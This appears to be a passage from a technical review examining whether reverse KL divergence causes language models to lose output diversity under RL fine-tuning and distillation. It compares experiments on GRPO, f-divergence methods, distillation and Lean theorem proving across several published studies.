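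They also write that an answer that training does not sample loses probability when the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is true once the model is mostly right. Earlier in training, an unsampled answer can gain a little because the wrong answers are losing probability. In the batch without b, b rises from 0.100 to 0.105. The danger to b comes later, when the model is mostly right and still often fails to sample it. At 99% accuracy in the table above, a group of eight samples misses b about 72% of the time.

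To check the theory, Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy with three correct outputs, whose probabilities they could observe exactly. GRPO concentrated the policy on whichever correct output was most likely at the start. When all outputs started equally likely, the policy still collapsed onto one, determined by chance. Chance could also explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs on choosing between 1 and 2 settled on 2, which the base model gave a lower probability.

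*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes two biases in training. Under selection bias, training is more likely to reinforce correct answers that already have a high probability under the base model. Under reinforcement bias, an answer's gain in probability is proportional to its base probability. Only selection bias reduces variety among the correct answers, because proportional gains leave the ratios between their probabilities unchanged.

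### Path-finding with and without a penalty

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens after a model becomes perfectly accurate. The model receives a start node and a destination node in a network and must write out a valid path between them. Most pairs can have several valid paths, so the model can be accurate without dropping any of them.

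They prove that policy-gradient training without a penalty tends to reduce diversity even at 100% accuracy. The scores of the valid next nodes don't change on average, but each batch of samples shifts them at random, so an even split becomes uneven. For example, suppose two correct answers each have probability 0.5, and the policy is updated on one sample with a step size of 1. The sampled answer rises to 0.73 and the other falls to 0.27. The average change in each score is zero, but the policy becomes less varied whichever answer is sampled.

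This result assumes that a correct answer always earns a positive reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a group of all-correct answers produces no update, and this drift stops. A model trained with GRPO can still lose variety before that point because the gap between common and rare answers grows.

Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to find paths in a random network of 100 nodes. They first used supervised fine-tuning on ten sampled paths for each training pair of nodes, then reinforcement learning. They measured diversity by counting the distinct correct paths in 100 samples for the same pair. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% training accuracy and stayed there while its diversity kept falling, until it produced only one path per pair. Accuracy on new pairs also fell as training continued with little diversity left.

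With a penalty for moving away from the supervised model, the policy kept many paths but did not reach full training accuracy. A stronger penalty preserved more diversity but lowered accuracy further. Removing the penalty led to the collapse, even though the penalty was the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, to which the popular explanation attributes the loss of diversity.

Their theory also shows that training with the penalty can stop at a policy that has dropped some valid nodes. At any stopping point, each possible next node has a probability that is either proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{v/\lambda}$ or zero, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight and $v$ is the chance that a path through that node is valid. Dropped nodes can stay at zero because training on the policy's own samples never visits them. A softmax model can only approach zero probability, but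 a node that it almost never samples recovers very slowly.

Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which trains the model to predict the value of each next step. With rewards for individual steps, the model gives all valid next nodes the same score and stays both accurate and diverse. This comparison is less clean than the natural-gradient example because the rewards changed along with the algorithm. With a reward only at the end of the path, Q-learning's accuracy fell almost to zero.

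### When the divergence changes the path

Two divergences with the same optimum can still lead to different results if training stops early. Lochab and colleagues' proposed remedy, UCPO, adds a penalty that pulls the policy towards an even split among correct answers. Let $u$ be the even split and $q$ the policy's distribution over correct answers. Both $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, u)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, q)$ are zero only when $q = u$, but they differ in how strongly they raise the score of a rare answer:

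| Policy's split between two correct answers | Push from $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, u)$ | Push from $\mathrm{KL}(u \,\Vert\, q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.499 |

Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, u)$, averages over the policy, so its effect on an answer weakens as the policy produces that answer less often. Lochab and colleagues chose forward KL for this reason. A weaker version of premise 3 therefore still holds for flexible models. Even if something else removed a mode, reverse KL may restore it too slowly.

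Forward KL keeps this advantage only if training can estimate the divergence. UCPO gives more weight to the rarer correct answers in each batch, so it cannot reinforce an answer missing from the batch.

They trained three models on mathematics problems with GRPO and with UCPO, without a reference penalty in either. Averaged over five benchmarks, the results in per cent were:

| Starting model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
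|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points and lowered pass@1 by about two points for the smallest model and hardly at all for the others. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the training path, though, because UCPO also changes the optimum from any mixture of correct answers to an even mixture.

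### The precedent of adversarial networks

Researchers had a similar debate in the 2010s about generative adversarial networks (GANs), the image generators that the term "mode collapse" comes from. A GAN trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. In theory, the original GAN minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which many researchers considered closer to reverse KL than to forward KL. They thought this explained why GANs made sharp images but covered only a few modes.

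By 2016 there were two strong objections to the idea that GANs drop modes because of the divergence they minimise. First, Nowozin and colleagues' f-GAN method made it possible to train GANs with other divergences, and those trained with forward KL still made sharp images and tended to cover few modes. Second, reverse KL favours covering as many of the target's modes as the model can represent, but GANs often produced fewer.

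The training procedure can cause a generator to drop modes. In one test, ordinary training on a mixture of Gaussians made the generator jump from one mode to another without ever covering them all. When researchers computed each generator update by looking several discriminator updates ahead, the generator covered every mode.

GANs are an imperfect guide to language models. A GAN minimises its stated divergence only if the discriminator is optimal, so GANs designed to minimise forward KL may not have done so. Preference tuning, unlike GAN training, also has no discriminator that changes in response to each update. Still, GANs show that a model can lose modes for reasons that its stated divergence does not explain.

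### Distillation with a known target

Distillation is a more direct test for language models. It trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities, so the target is known, and researchers can change the divergence without changing the target.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* that neither the mode-seeking usually attributed to reverse KL nor the mass-covering attributed to forward KL appears when language models are distilled. They find that both KLs converge to the same result after enough passes through the data, though developers seldom train for that long. They also find that early in training, forward KL concentrates on the teacher's most likely tokens and reverse KL on its unlikely ones. They therefore combine the two and adjust the weight on each as training proceeds.

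*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects that this equivalence requires a student with enough capacity and training that reaches the global optimum, conditions that rarely hold for language models. It argues that when a small student has to imitate a large teacher, reverse KL makes the task easier by concentrating on the dominant modes.

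Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, show when each side is right. Near the optimum, the two KLs have almost the same gradient. If the teacher gives two answers probability 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the gradient with respect to the student's log-odds is 0.010 for both KLs. If the student instead gives them 0.9 and 0.1, as in the first row of the table for UCPO, the gradient of forward KL is twice that of reverse KL. The choice of divergence therefore matters only if the student starts far from the teacher or cannot match it.

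They also built a toy model to study the second case. Its softmax can represent any distribution over 64 tokens, but the same weights must serve many contexts at once, as in a real language model. With too many contexts, the student can't match the teacher in all of them. After training, its average entropy compares with the teacher's as follows:

| How well the student can match the teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
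|---|---|---|
| Almost perfectly | About equal | About equal |
| Imperfectly | Higher | Lower |
| Very poorly | Higher | Higher |

A language model can therefore be flexible enough to fit any single prompt but lack the capacity to fit all its prompts at once. In that middle range, reverse KL does narrow the student's distribution, as in premise 3. The last row is an exception because reverse KL also contains a term that rewards entropy, and this term dominates when the teacher's distribution is very flat.

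The effect also appears in real models. Zucchet and Linderman trained a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters to imitate larger Qwen3 models on mathematics. They independently varied the per-token divergence and whether the student wrote the training answers (on-policy distillation) or the teacher did (off-policy distillation). Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model wrote the answers. Training on the student's own answers raised entropy slightly, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of the divergence. They ran each setting only once, and per-token entropy is only a rough guide to whether a model has dropped modes because, as Lochab and colleagues point out, a model can be uncertain about individual tokens and still keep returning to the same few solutions.

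### What on-policy distillation loses

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Directed Distillation*, tested a case where capacity should not be the obstacle. In one experiment, the student was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was a model of the same size that GRPO had trained on mathematics. The student wrote the answers, and at each token training compared the student's probability for the chosen token with the teacher's, a sampled form of reverse KL. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the scores in per cent were:

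| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 22.5 | 56.7 |
| Teacher | 53.5 | 73.3 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 51.8 | 65.7 |
| With forward KL on uncertain tokens | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 53.3 | 70.0 |

After distillation, the student nearly matched its teacher on pass@1 but trailed by 7.6 points on pass@16. It trailed on pass@16 in all four competitions and at both model sizes tested, though sometimes by less than a point. Its pass@16 was always well above its level before distillation, so the student failed to acquire the teacher's full range but did not lose coverage overall.

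The fourth row shows the method from *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), which treats reverse KL as mode-seeking and adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain. The method improved pass@16 by 0.9 to 5.6 points over ordinary on-policy distillation across the eight comparisons.

Yang and colleagues gained more, between 1.8 and 8.3 points, without using forward KL. They prove that the effect of a small update on entropy depends on both the student's current probabilities and the teacher's score. Reinforcing a token that is already likely lowers entropy, while reinforcing an unlikely one can raise it. Most of the entropy loss came from the many tokens on which student and teacher already nearly agreed. Their method shrinks the updates that lower entropy, most strongly where the two models agree. A student that matched the teacher exactly would still receive no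 update, so the gain comes from changing how training approaches that match.

Diversity loss can compound in self-distillation, where the teacher is the student with extra information in its prompt, such as feedback or a correct solution. In Zucchet and Linderman's tests on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed under reverse KL because the teacher narrowed along with the student. Under a mixture of forward and reverse KL, entropy also collapsed when the teacher was always the latest copy of the student, but not when the teacher followed the student slowly.

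Some of the loss of diversity comes from the training target itself. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum for self-distillation when the teacher sees a correct answer sampled from the model. Unlike the usual RLVR target, this optimum favours answers that resemble the model's other correct answers, so it can make a dominant approach more dominant. In the paper's experiments on path-finding and science questions, self-distilled models matched or beat reinforcement learning on average accuracy but gave less varied answers, and they failed on new problems that required different strategies.

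## Experiments that replace reverse KL with other divergences

If reverse KL causes the loss of diversity, forward KL to the same target should prevent it. A clean test would hold the target, the data and the starting model fixed and change only the divergence. Few experiments do this, largely because forward KL is hard to estimate from a policy's own answers. Researchers usually take answers from another source or use an easier loss instead, and either change could itself affect diversity.

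### A policy gradient for any f-divergence

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, introduced f-DPG, a method that can minimise any f-divergence between a policy and a target. Write the divergence as an average over the target,

$$D(\pi, p) = \sum_y p(y)\, g\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right)$$

where $g$ is convex and $g(1) = 0$. Here $g(t) = t \log t$ gives reverse KL and $g(t) = -\log t$ gives forward KL. Differentiating each term gives $g'(\pi/p)\, \nabla \pi$, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$,

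$$\nabla D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[g'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right) \nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient with $-g'(\pi/p)$ in place of the reward, so Go and colleagues call that quantity a pseudo-reward. Its size depends only on how far the policy is from giving an answer the right probability. In this table each pseudo-reward is shifted to be zero when the two probabilities are equal, which leaves the average gradient unchanged:

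| $p(y)/\pi(y)$ | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −2.3 | −0.60 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −4.6 | −0.68 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | −0.69 | −0.5 |

Forward KL gives a huge bonus to an answer that the policy produces far too rarely, but subtracts at most 1 for an answer that the target rules out. With reverse KL, the bonus grows slowly and the penalty has no limit. Jensen–Shannon, which compares both distributions with their average, gives mild bonuses and penalties. With total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, the bonus or penalty depends only on whether an answer is too rare or too common.

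### Why forward KL is noisy

The large bonuses cause problems when the answers are sampled from the policy. Suppose the target gives two answers 50% each and the policy gives them 99% and 1%. The correct forward-KL gradient pushes the policy's log-odds towards the rare answer by 0.49. But 99 samples in 100 contribute a push of only about 0.005 each, while a sample of the rare answer contributes about 48.5. About half of all batches of 64 miss the rare answer, as in the earlier GRPO example. If it appears once, the batch's average push is 0.76, about 1.5 times the correct value. Reverse KL also depends on sampling the rare answer, but that sample's push is only 4.5, so the updates stay small.

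The ratios get far more extreme for whole texts. If the target distribution gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the policy does, it gives the whole answer a probability about 17,000 times higher. The forward-KL pseudo-reward is this ratio, so one such sample can dominate a batch. The reverse-KL pseudo-reward is the logarithm of the ratio, 9.8.

Forward KL also needs the target's normalising constant $Z$, which drops out of reverse KL. An error in $Z$ rescales the bonuses, so Go and colleagues estimate it with a running average over all samples so far.

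None of this applies when the samples come from the target, as in supervised fine-tuning, but nobody can sample directly from an RLHF target.

### Four divergences on GPT-2

Go and colleagues ran most of their tests on the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and on texts of up to 40 tokens. They tuned the training settings on forward KL and used the same settings for all four divergences, which if anything favoured forward KL.

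The first task has the same form as RLHF. The reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text is positive, and $\beta = 0.1$, so the target distribution is GPT-2's distribution reweighted by that probability to the tenth power.

| Divergence | Entropy | Overlap between samples | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159 | 0.62 | 58.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 158 | 0.64 | 59.7 |
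| Total variation | 158 | 0.65 | 59.5 |
| Reverse KL | 151 | 0.70 | 53.2 |

Training with reverse KL produced the most positive texts and, judging by their lower perplexity under a separate model, the most fluent, but also the least varied. It brought the policy closest to the target as measured by reverse KL, but no closer by the other three measures. Training with the other divergences brought the policy closer by all four measures. The target was held fixed, and the results were as premise 3 predicts.

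The second task was to include a word, such as "amazing", which GPT-2 uses in about one text in 1,000, or "Wikileaks", which it uses in about eight in a million. One version of the target was GPT-2's distribution restricted to texts with the word. Reverse KL to this target is infinite because GPT-2 always gives some probability to texts without the word, so the reverse KL experiments used the softer target that RLHF would have with a 0/1 reward.

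Forward KL did worst. Its models used the word in 45% of texts, against 60% for reverse KL and total variation and 66% for Jensen–Shannon. They were also further from the target than the others, even when measured by forward KL. Go and colleagues attribute this to the variance of the pseudo-rewards. A bigger batch reduced the variance, but forward KL still trailed. Reverse KL again tended to lower the entropy, yet the overlap between samples was almost the same for all four divergences, at 0.66 or 0.67. So reverse KL clearly reduced variety only on the first task.

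They also tested whether limited model capacity explains the narrowing. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews and then trained it to match the original GPT-2, which has the same architecture, so an exact match was possible. Under reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply at first and then recovered as the policy converged on the target. Under forward KL, progress was slow, and measured by total variation the policy moved away from the target. The narrowing under reverse KL was temporary in this case, but stopping training before entropy recovered would have left a narrow model.

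In the sentiment task, the ranking of the divergences stayed much the same for models up to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. That model is still small, and texts of 40 tokens are short compared with the reasoning that RLVR trains.

### f-DPO changes the penalty

In 2023 Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that ran the path-finding experiments) similarly generalised DPO. *The Choice of Divergence* describes their method, f-DPO, as replacing the reverse KL penalty for moving away from the reference model with a general f-divergence.

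DPO's derivation carries over almost unchanged. With the penalty written as $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, g(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, the optimal policy satisfies

$$r(y) = \beta\, g'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) + \text{constant}$$

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, and the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\, g'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\right) - \beta\, g'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right)$$

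Reverse KL has $g'(t) = \log t + 1$, which gives ordinary DPO. The derivation requires $g'(t)$ to fall to minus infinity as the ratio $t$ approaches zero. Otherwise the optimal policy can give some answers zero probability, and the equation for the reward fails for those answers. This condition rules out total variation but not forward KL or Jensen–Shannon.

The choice of $g$ changes how much the loss rewards putting more probability on answers the policy already favours, and forward KL and Jensen–Shannon reward this much less than ordinary DPO does. Suppose the policy produces the preferred answer twice as often as the reference model does. Raising that ratio to 100 adds 3.9 to the difference inside the brackets under ordinary DPO (before multiplying by $\beta$), but only 0.49 with forward KL and 0.40 with Jensen–Shannon.

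Still, f-DPO cannot test the corollary. Its forward KL penalty, like any reversed penalty, changes the target from $p$ to $p_{\text{fwd}}$, so a model's outputs could be more varied because the target is broader.

### Lean proofs and the alpha-divergences

The closest test of the corollary on a modern task is by Kruszewski and colleagues. Their target is the base model with its incorrect answers removed, and they approach it with alpha-divergences, in a version of f-DPG called α-DPG. Their $\alpha$ runs in the opposite direction to Minka's, so the values here are 1 minus theirs. The pseudo-reward is

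$$\min\!\left(\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right)$$

The cap of 10 limits the variance. Without it, training was unstable for $\alpha$ of about 0.5 and above. Even the run at $\alpha = 1$ only approximates forward KL, because with the cap, a proof that the policy makes 1,000 times too rare gets the same bonus as one it makes 11 times too rare.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, on about 10,000 Lean problems and generated 256 proofs for each of 200 other problems. The last column shows the entropy of the tactics, the commands that make up a Lean proof.

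| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Tactic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 86.5 | 2.81 |
| $\alpha = 1$ (forward KL) | 61.8 | 88.0 | 2.64 |
| $\alpha = 0.75$ | 62.1 | 88.5 | 2.65 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 62.8 | 86.5 | 2.62 |
| $\alpha = 0.25$ | 64.8 | 86.5 | 2.52 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 67.0 | 86.0 | 2.34 |
| $\alpha = 0.01$ | 70.6 | 82.5 | 1.70 |
| $\alpha = 0.001$ | 71.7 | 81.5 | 1.57 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 1.64 |
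| GRPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 60.7 | 87.0 | 2.67 |

Each test problem is worth half a point of pass@256. The best run therefore solved only four more problems than the untrained model, while GRPO without a penalty solved 11 fewer. GRPO and the run at $\alpha = 0.001$ made many problems of medium difficulty easy but stopped solving others altogether. At $\alpha = 0.75$, only three problems went from solved to unsolved. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, GRPO wrote the same proof all 16 times.

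Most of the change happens between $\alpha = 0.25$ and 0, and their own mathematics explains why. If $c$ is the policy's accuracy and $\pi_c$ is the policy restricted to its correct answers, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, \pi) = \frac{1 - c^{\,1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} + c^{\,1-\alpha}\, D_\alpha(p \,\|\, \pi_c)$$

The first part penalises wrong answers and the second penalises the wrong mix of correct ones. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the first part grows like $(1-c)/\alpha$ while the second stays finite. At $\alpha = 0.001$, raising accuracy from 90% to 91% lowers the divergence by about 10, but dropping half of the correct answers raises it by only about 0.6. Training at this setting is close to maximising accuracy alone, which is why it ends up close to GRPO without a penalty. Sweeping over $\alpha$ therefore mainly changes how much weight the mix of correct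 answers gets.

The last row of the results is awkward for the claim that the divergence causes the loss. At $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF target contains almost no wrong answers, even on hard problems. GRPO with this penalty therefore has almost the same target as the forward-KL run, approaches it with the opposite divergence, and scores within about a point of it on both measures. (If the penalty was the usual $k_3$ in the loss, its gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, and the contrast between the two runs is less sharp.)

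No run came near the target on the test problems. The target is the filtered base model, which solves a problem on every attempt if the base model ever solves it. Its pass@1 would therefore be at least 86.5%, while the best run in the sweep reached about 72%. These experiments compare how policies move over 200 training steps and do not show where they would settle. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the divergence matters because it changes the path taken during training or because it changes the optimum. They suggest starting with a mass-covering divergence and shifting towards a mode-seeking one during training. If a model trained this way kept more diversity than one trained near reverse KL throughout, that would show that the training path matters.

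### Forward KL or rehearsal?

DPH-RL, the method in *The Choice of Divergence*, avoids the variance problem by estimating its divergence with samples drawn from the reference model. Before training, the reference model answers every problem eight times. Problems it nearly always solves go into an easy set (for Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold was six correct answers), and the rest go into a hard set. The model trains on the hard set by reinforcement learning with no divergence penalty. On the easy set it gets no reward and trains only to reduce its divergence from the reference model, estimated using a stored correct answer.

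In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Llama on Bird, a benchmark of SQL database queries. They then tested it on Bird, Spider (a second SQL benchmark) and mathematics. The mathematics column shows the average of pass@8, pass@16 or pass@64 over six benchmarks.

| | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
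| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| DPH-RL, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 60.8 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| DPH-RL, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 60.5 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

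Forward KL did no better than the reverse-KL penalty on the training benchmark, but it better preserved the model's other abilities. Models trained with reverse KL or with no penalty still solved only about 85% of the problems the original model could solve. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues built a model that wrote SQL in five styles and sampled 32 answers per question from it. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in one style, and using forward KL instead greatly reduced this narrowing.

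Experience replay, the practice of mixing old examples into new training, could explain much of the benefit. Minimising forward KL on stored answers is the same as supervised fine-tuning on them, and Li and colleagues describe this version of DPH-RL as a form of experience replay. This version also differs from the reverse-KL baseline in the direction of the KL, the source of the samples, the problems to which the penalty applies, and whether the easy problems earn rewards. The baseline follows the standard GRPO implementation, which normally has a forward-KL gradient already, so the direction may be the smallest of these differences.

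The rows for $\alpha$ help to separate the explanations because those runs keep both the stored answers and the split between easy and hard problems. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the divergence is close to reverse KL, yet the mathematics score is 57.9, against 52.6 for DAPO and 48.5 for the reverse-KL penalty. Forward KL adds another 3.1 points. So about 5 of the 8 points that separate forward KL from DAPO come with a divergence that is supposed to be mode-seeking. On Spider, by contrast, DPH-RL at $\alpha = 0.2$ is no better than GRPO, and pass@16 rises steadily with $\alpha$.

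Even the rise with $\alpha$ has a second possible cause. Under the paper's formulas, the intermediate divergences and Jensen–Shannon have zero gradient on a stored answer when the policy and the reference model give it the same probability, so they hold its probability there. The forward-KL loss is $-\log \pi(y)$ plus a constant, so minimizing it keeps raising the stored answer's probability, even above the reference model's. Part of forward KL's lead could therefore come from extra training on known correct answers.

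The amount of rehearsal also matters. When Li and colleagues used all 8,958 problems for both the reward and a Jensen–Shannon term, pass@16 rose to 76.6 on Bird and 90.3 on Spider, the best of any trained model, but single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4, below GRPO. They also tried rehearsing only the 692 problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts, keeping all eight answers to each. Pass@16 was then 73.5 on Bird and 87.2 on Spider, compared with 72.4 and 84.1 when they rehearsed one answer to each of 2,248 problems. Storing several answers per problem may preserve more variety than storing one answer to more problems, though the two runs also differ in which problems they rehearse.

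The gains carried over to other models. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon on a similar set of multi-attempt scores, compared with 67.7 for GRPO and 65.4 before training. Its average accuracy per attempt was about the same with forward KL and GRPO. The experiments don't include a run with reverse KL on the same stored answers, which would show how much of the gains depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The closest setting they test is $\alpha = 0.2$.

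### A test that favoured reverse KL

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports the opposite ranking. The usual GRPO penalty treats each token separately and doesn't account for how an early token changes what the model writes later. The paper's method bases each token's penalty on the log-ratios between policy and reference model for that token and all later ones, which restores the reverse-KL gradient for whole answers.

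Its ablation trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with this kind of penalty in both directions. All four runs used $k_3$, with its ratio inverted for forward KL, and two of them subtracted an average penalty as a baseline. The scores are pass@16, which measures coverage and so should favour a mass-covering penalty:

| | Forward, no baseline | Reverse, no baseline | Forward, baseline | Reverse, baseline |
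|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6 | 84.8 | 75.2 | 68.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 22.3 | 32.2 | 20.7 | 20.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9 | 11.8 | 10.5 | 19.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 | 79.2 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1 | 58.6 | 52.5 | 54.1 |
| MinervaMath | 46.4 | 48.0 | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Average | 47.8 | 52.4 | 46.4 | 47.9 |

Without the baseline, reverse KL leads on five of six benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. This is plausible because a model can spread probability over bad reasoning as easily as over good alternatives.

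The result is fragile, however. Adding the baseline to the estimator lowered the reverse-KL average by 4.5 points, about the size of its earlier lead over forward KL. The forward-KL runs also drew their samples from the policy, so noisy estimates may have hurt their performance. The experiment used only one small model.

The paper's main results are a stronger challenge to the popular explanation, since they compare the corrected reverse-KL penalty with no penalty. These are averages of pass@16 over the same six benchmarks:

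| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.2 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, usual penalty in the loss | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| GRPO, corrected reverse KL | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

The corrected reverse KL gave better coverage than no penalty at every model size. For the largest model, it improved coverage by 8 points and also kept entropy higher. If reverse KL towards the reference model caused the loss of coverage, adding it should have lowered these scores. The placement of the penalty also mattered, because training collapsed in all three models when the researchers instead subtracted it from the reward before GRPO's normalisation.

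### Distribution matching in 2026

Two newer methods try to get mass-covering behaviour without the unstable gradients. One is DMPO, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* presents as an approximation to forward KL. Within each group of sampled answers, DMPO compares the policy's shares with target shares proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a temperature.

The loss that DMPO minimises is the squared difference between the two sets of shares. Its inventors chose this over forward KL because the forward-KL gradient can explode when the policy has nearly given up on an answer. But the squared error removes the strong pull towards rare answers along with the instability. For two sampled answers with equal rewards, the push towards the rarer one is:

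| Policy's shares within the group | Squared error | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.49 |

By this measure, the loss is weaker than reverse KL at rescuing a rare answer.

Shares as uneven as these are unusual in DMPO, because it computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token. If two 200-token answers have averages that differ by 0.1, one whole answer is about 500 million times as probable as the other, but their shares are 52% and 48%. The loss can therefore be close to zero while the policy almost never produces one of the two answers. Like UCPO, DMPO can only act on answers that the policy has sampled.

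DMPO outperformed GRPO on problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are close to optimal. It scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality with text, compared with GRPO's 40.1%, and 43.1% with images, compared with 38.4%. It also gained about 2% on mathematics. Better solutions are consistent with more exploration, but the score does not measure how many different solutions a model finds. The gains are also weak evidence for forward KL, because DMPO's loss is not forward KL.

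Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, address the sampling problem more directly. Let $\Delta = \log \pi(y) - \log p(y)$ be the policy's error on an answer. For every f-divergence they construct a loss on $\Delta$ whose average gradient equals that of the divergence when the samples come from the policy. When the samples come from elsewhere, the loss still has its minimum at $\pi = p$, provided the samples cover everything that the target can produce. The losses for the two KLs are

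$$L_{\text{reverse}} = \tfrac12 \Delta^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{forward}} = e^{-\Delta} - 1 + \Delta$$

These are the estimators $k_2$ and $k_3$ with the target in place of the reference model, which is consistent with Tang and Munos's finding that $k_3$ in the loss has a forward-KL gradient. The reverse-KL loss is symmetric, so it is 10.6 whether an answer is 100 times too rare or 100 times too common. The forward-KL loss is 94.4 when the answer is too rare and 3.6 when it is too common.

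Because the samples can come from any source, a developer can train on answers from an older copy of the policy or from a stored collection, including answers the current policy no longer produces. According to Fawkes and Hartford, the developers of the Kimi K2 language model already use a version of the squared loss, which has the reverse-KL gradient when the samples come from the current policy.

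On a synthetic grid with many separate peaks, policies trained with forward-KL and Hellinger losses found more of the peaks than those trained with the squared loss. In language models and molecule generators, tuning with the mass-covering losses produced policies with higher entropy. Higher entropy in a language model is weaker evidence of mode coverage than the grid result, which shows it directly, because entropy can also come from varied wording or more mistakes.

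### Precision against coverage

When the target, the model and the source of the samples stay the same, moving from reverse KL towards forward KL usually increases coverage and reduces precision. In the Lean experiments, training near reverse KL raised pass@1 by 16.4 points but lowered pass@256 by 5, while forward KL raised pass@1 by 6.5 points and pass@256 by 1.5. Which is better depends on how many attempts a user can make. GRPO did much better than the untrained prover on a single attempt, but worse with 16 attempts.

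GRPO with a strong penalty performed about as well as forward KL. A GRPO variant that gives extra reward to unlikely correct proofs scored 67.7 on pass@1 and 86.0 on pass@256, nearly identical to $\alpha = 0.1$. On this task, a developer who wants more coverage can therefore change the divergence, the penalty's weight or the reward, with similar results.

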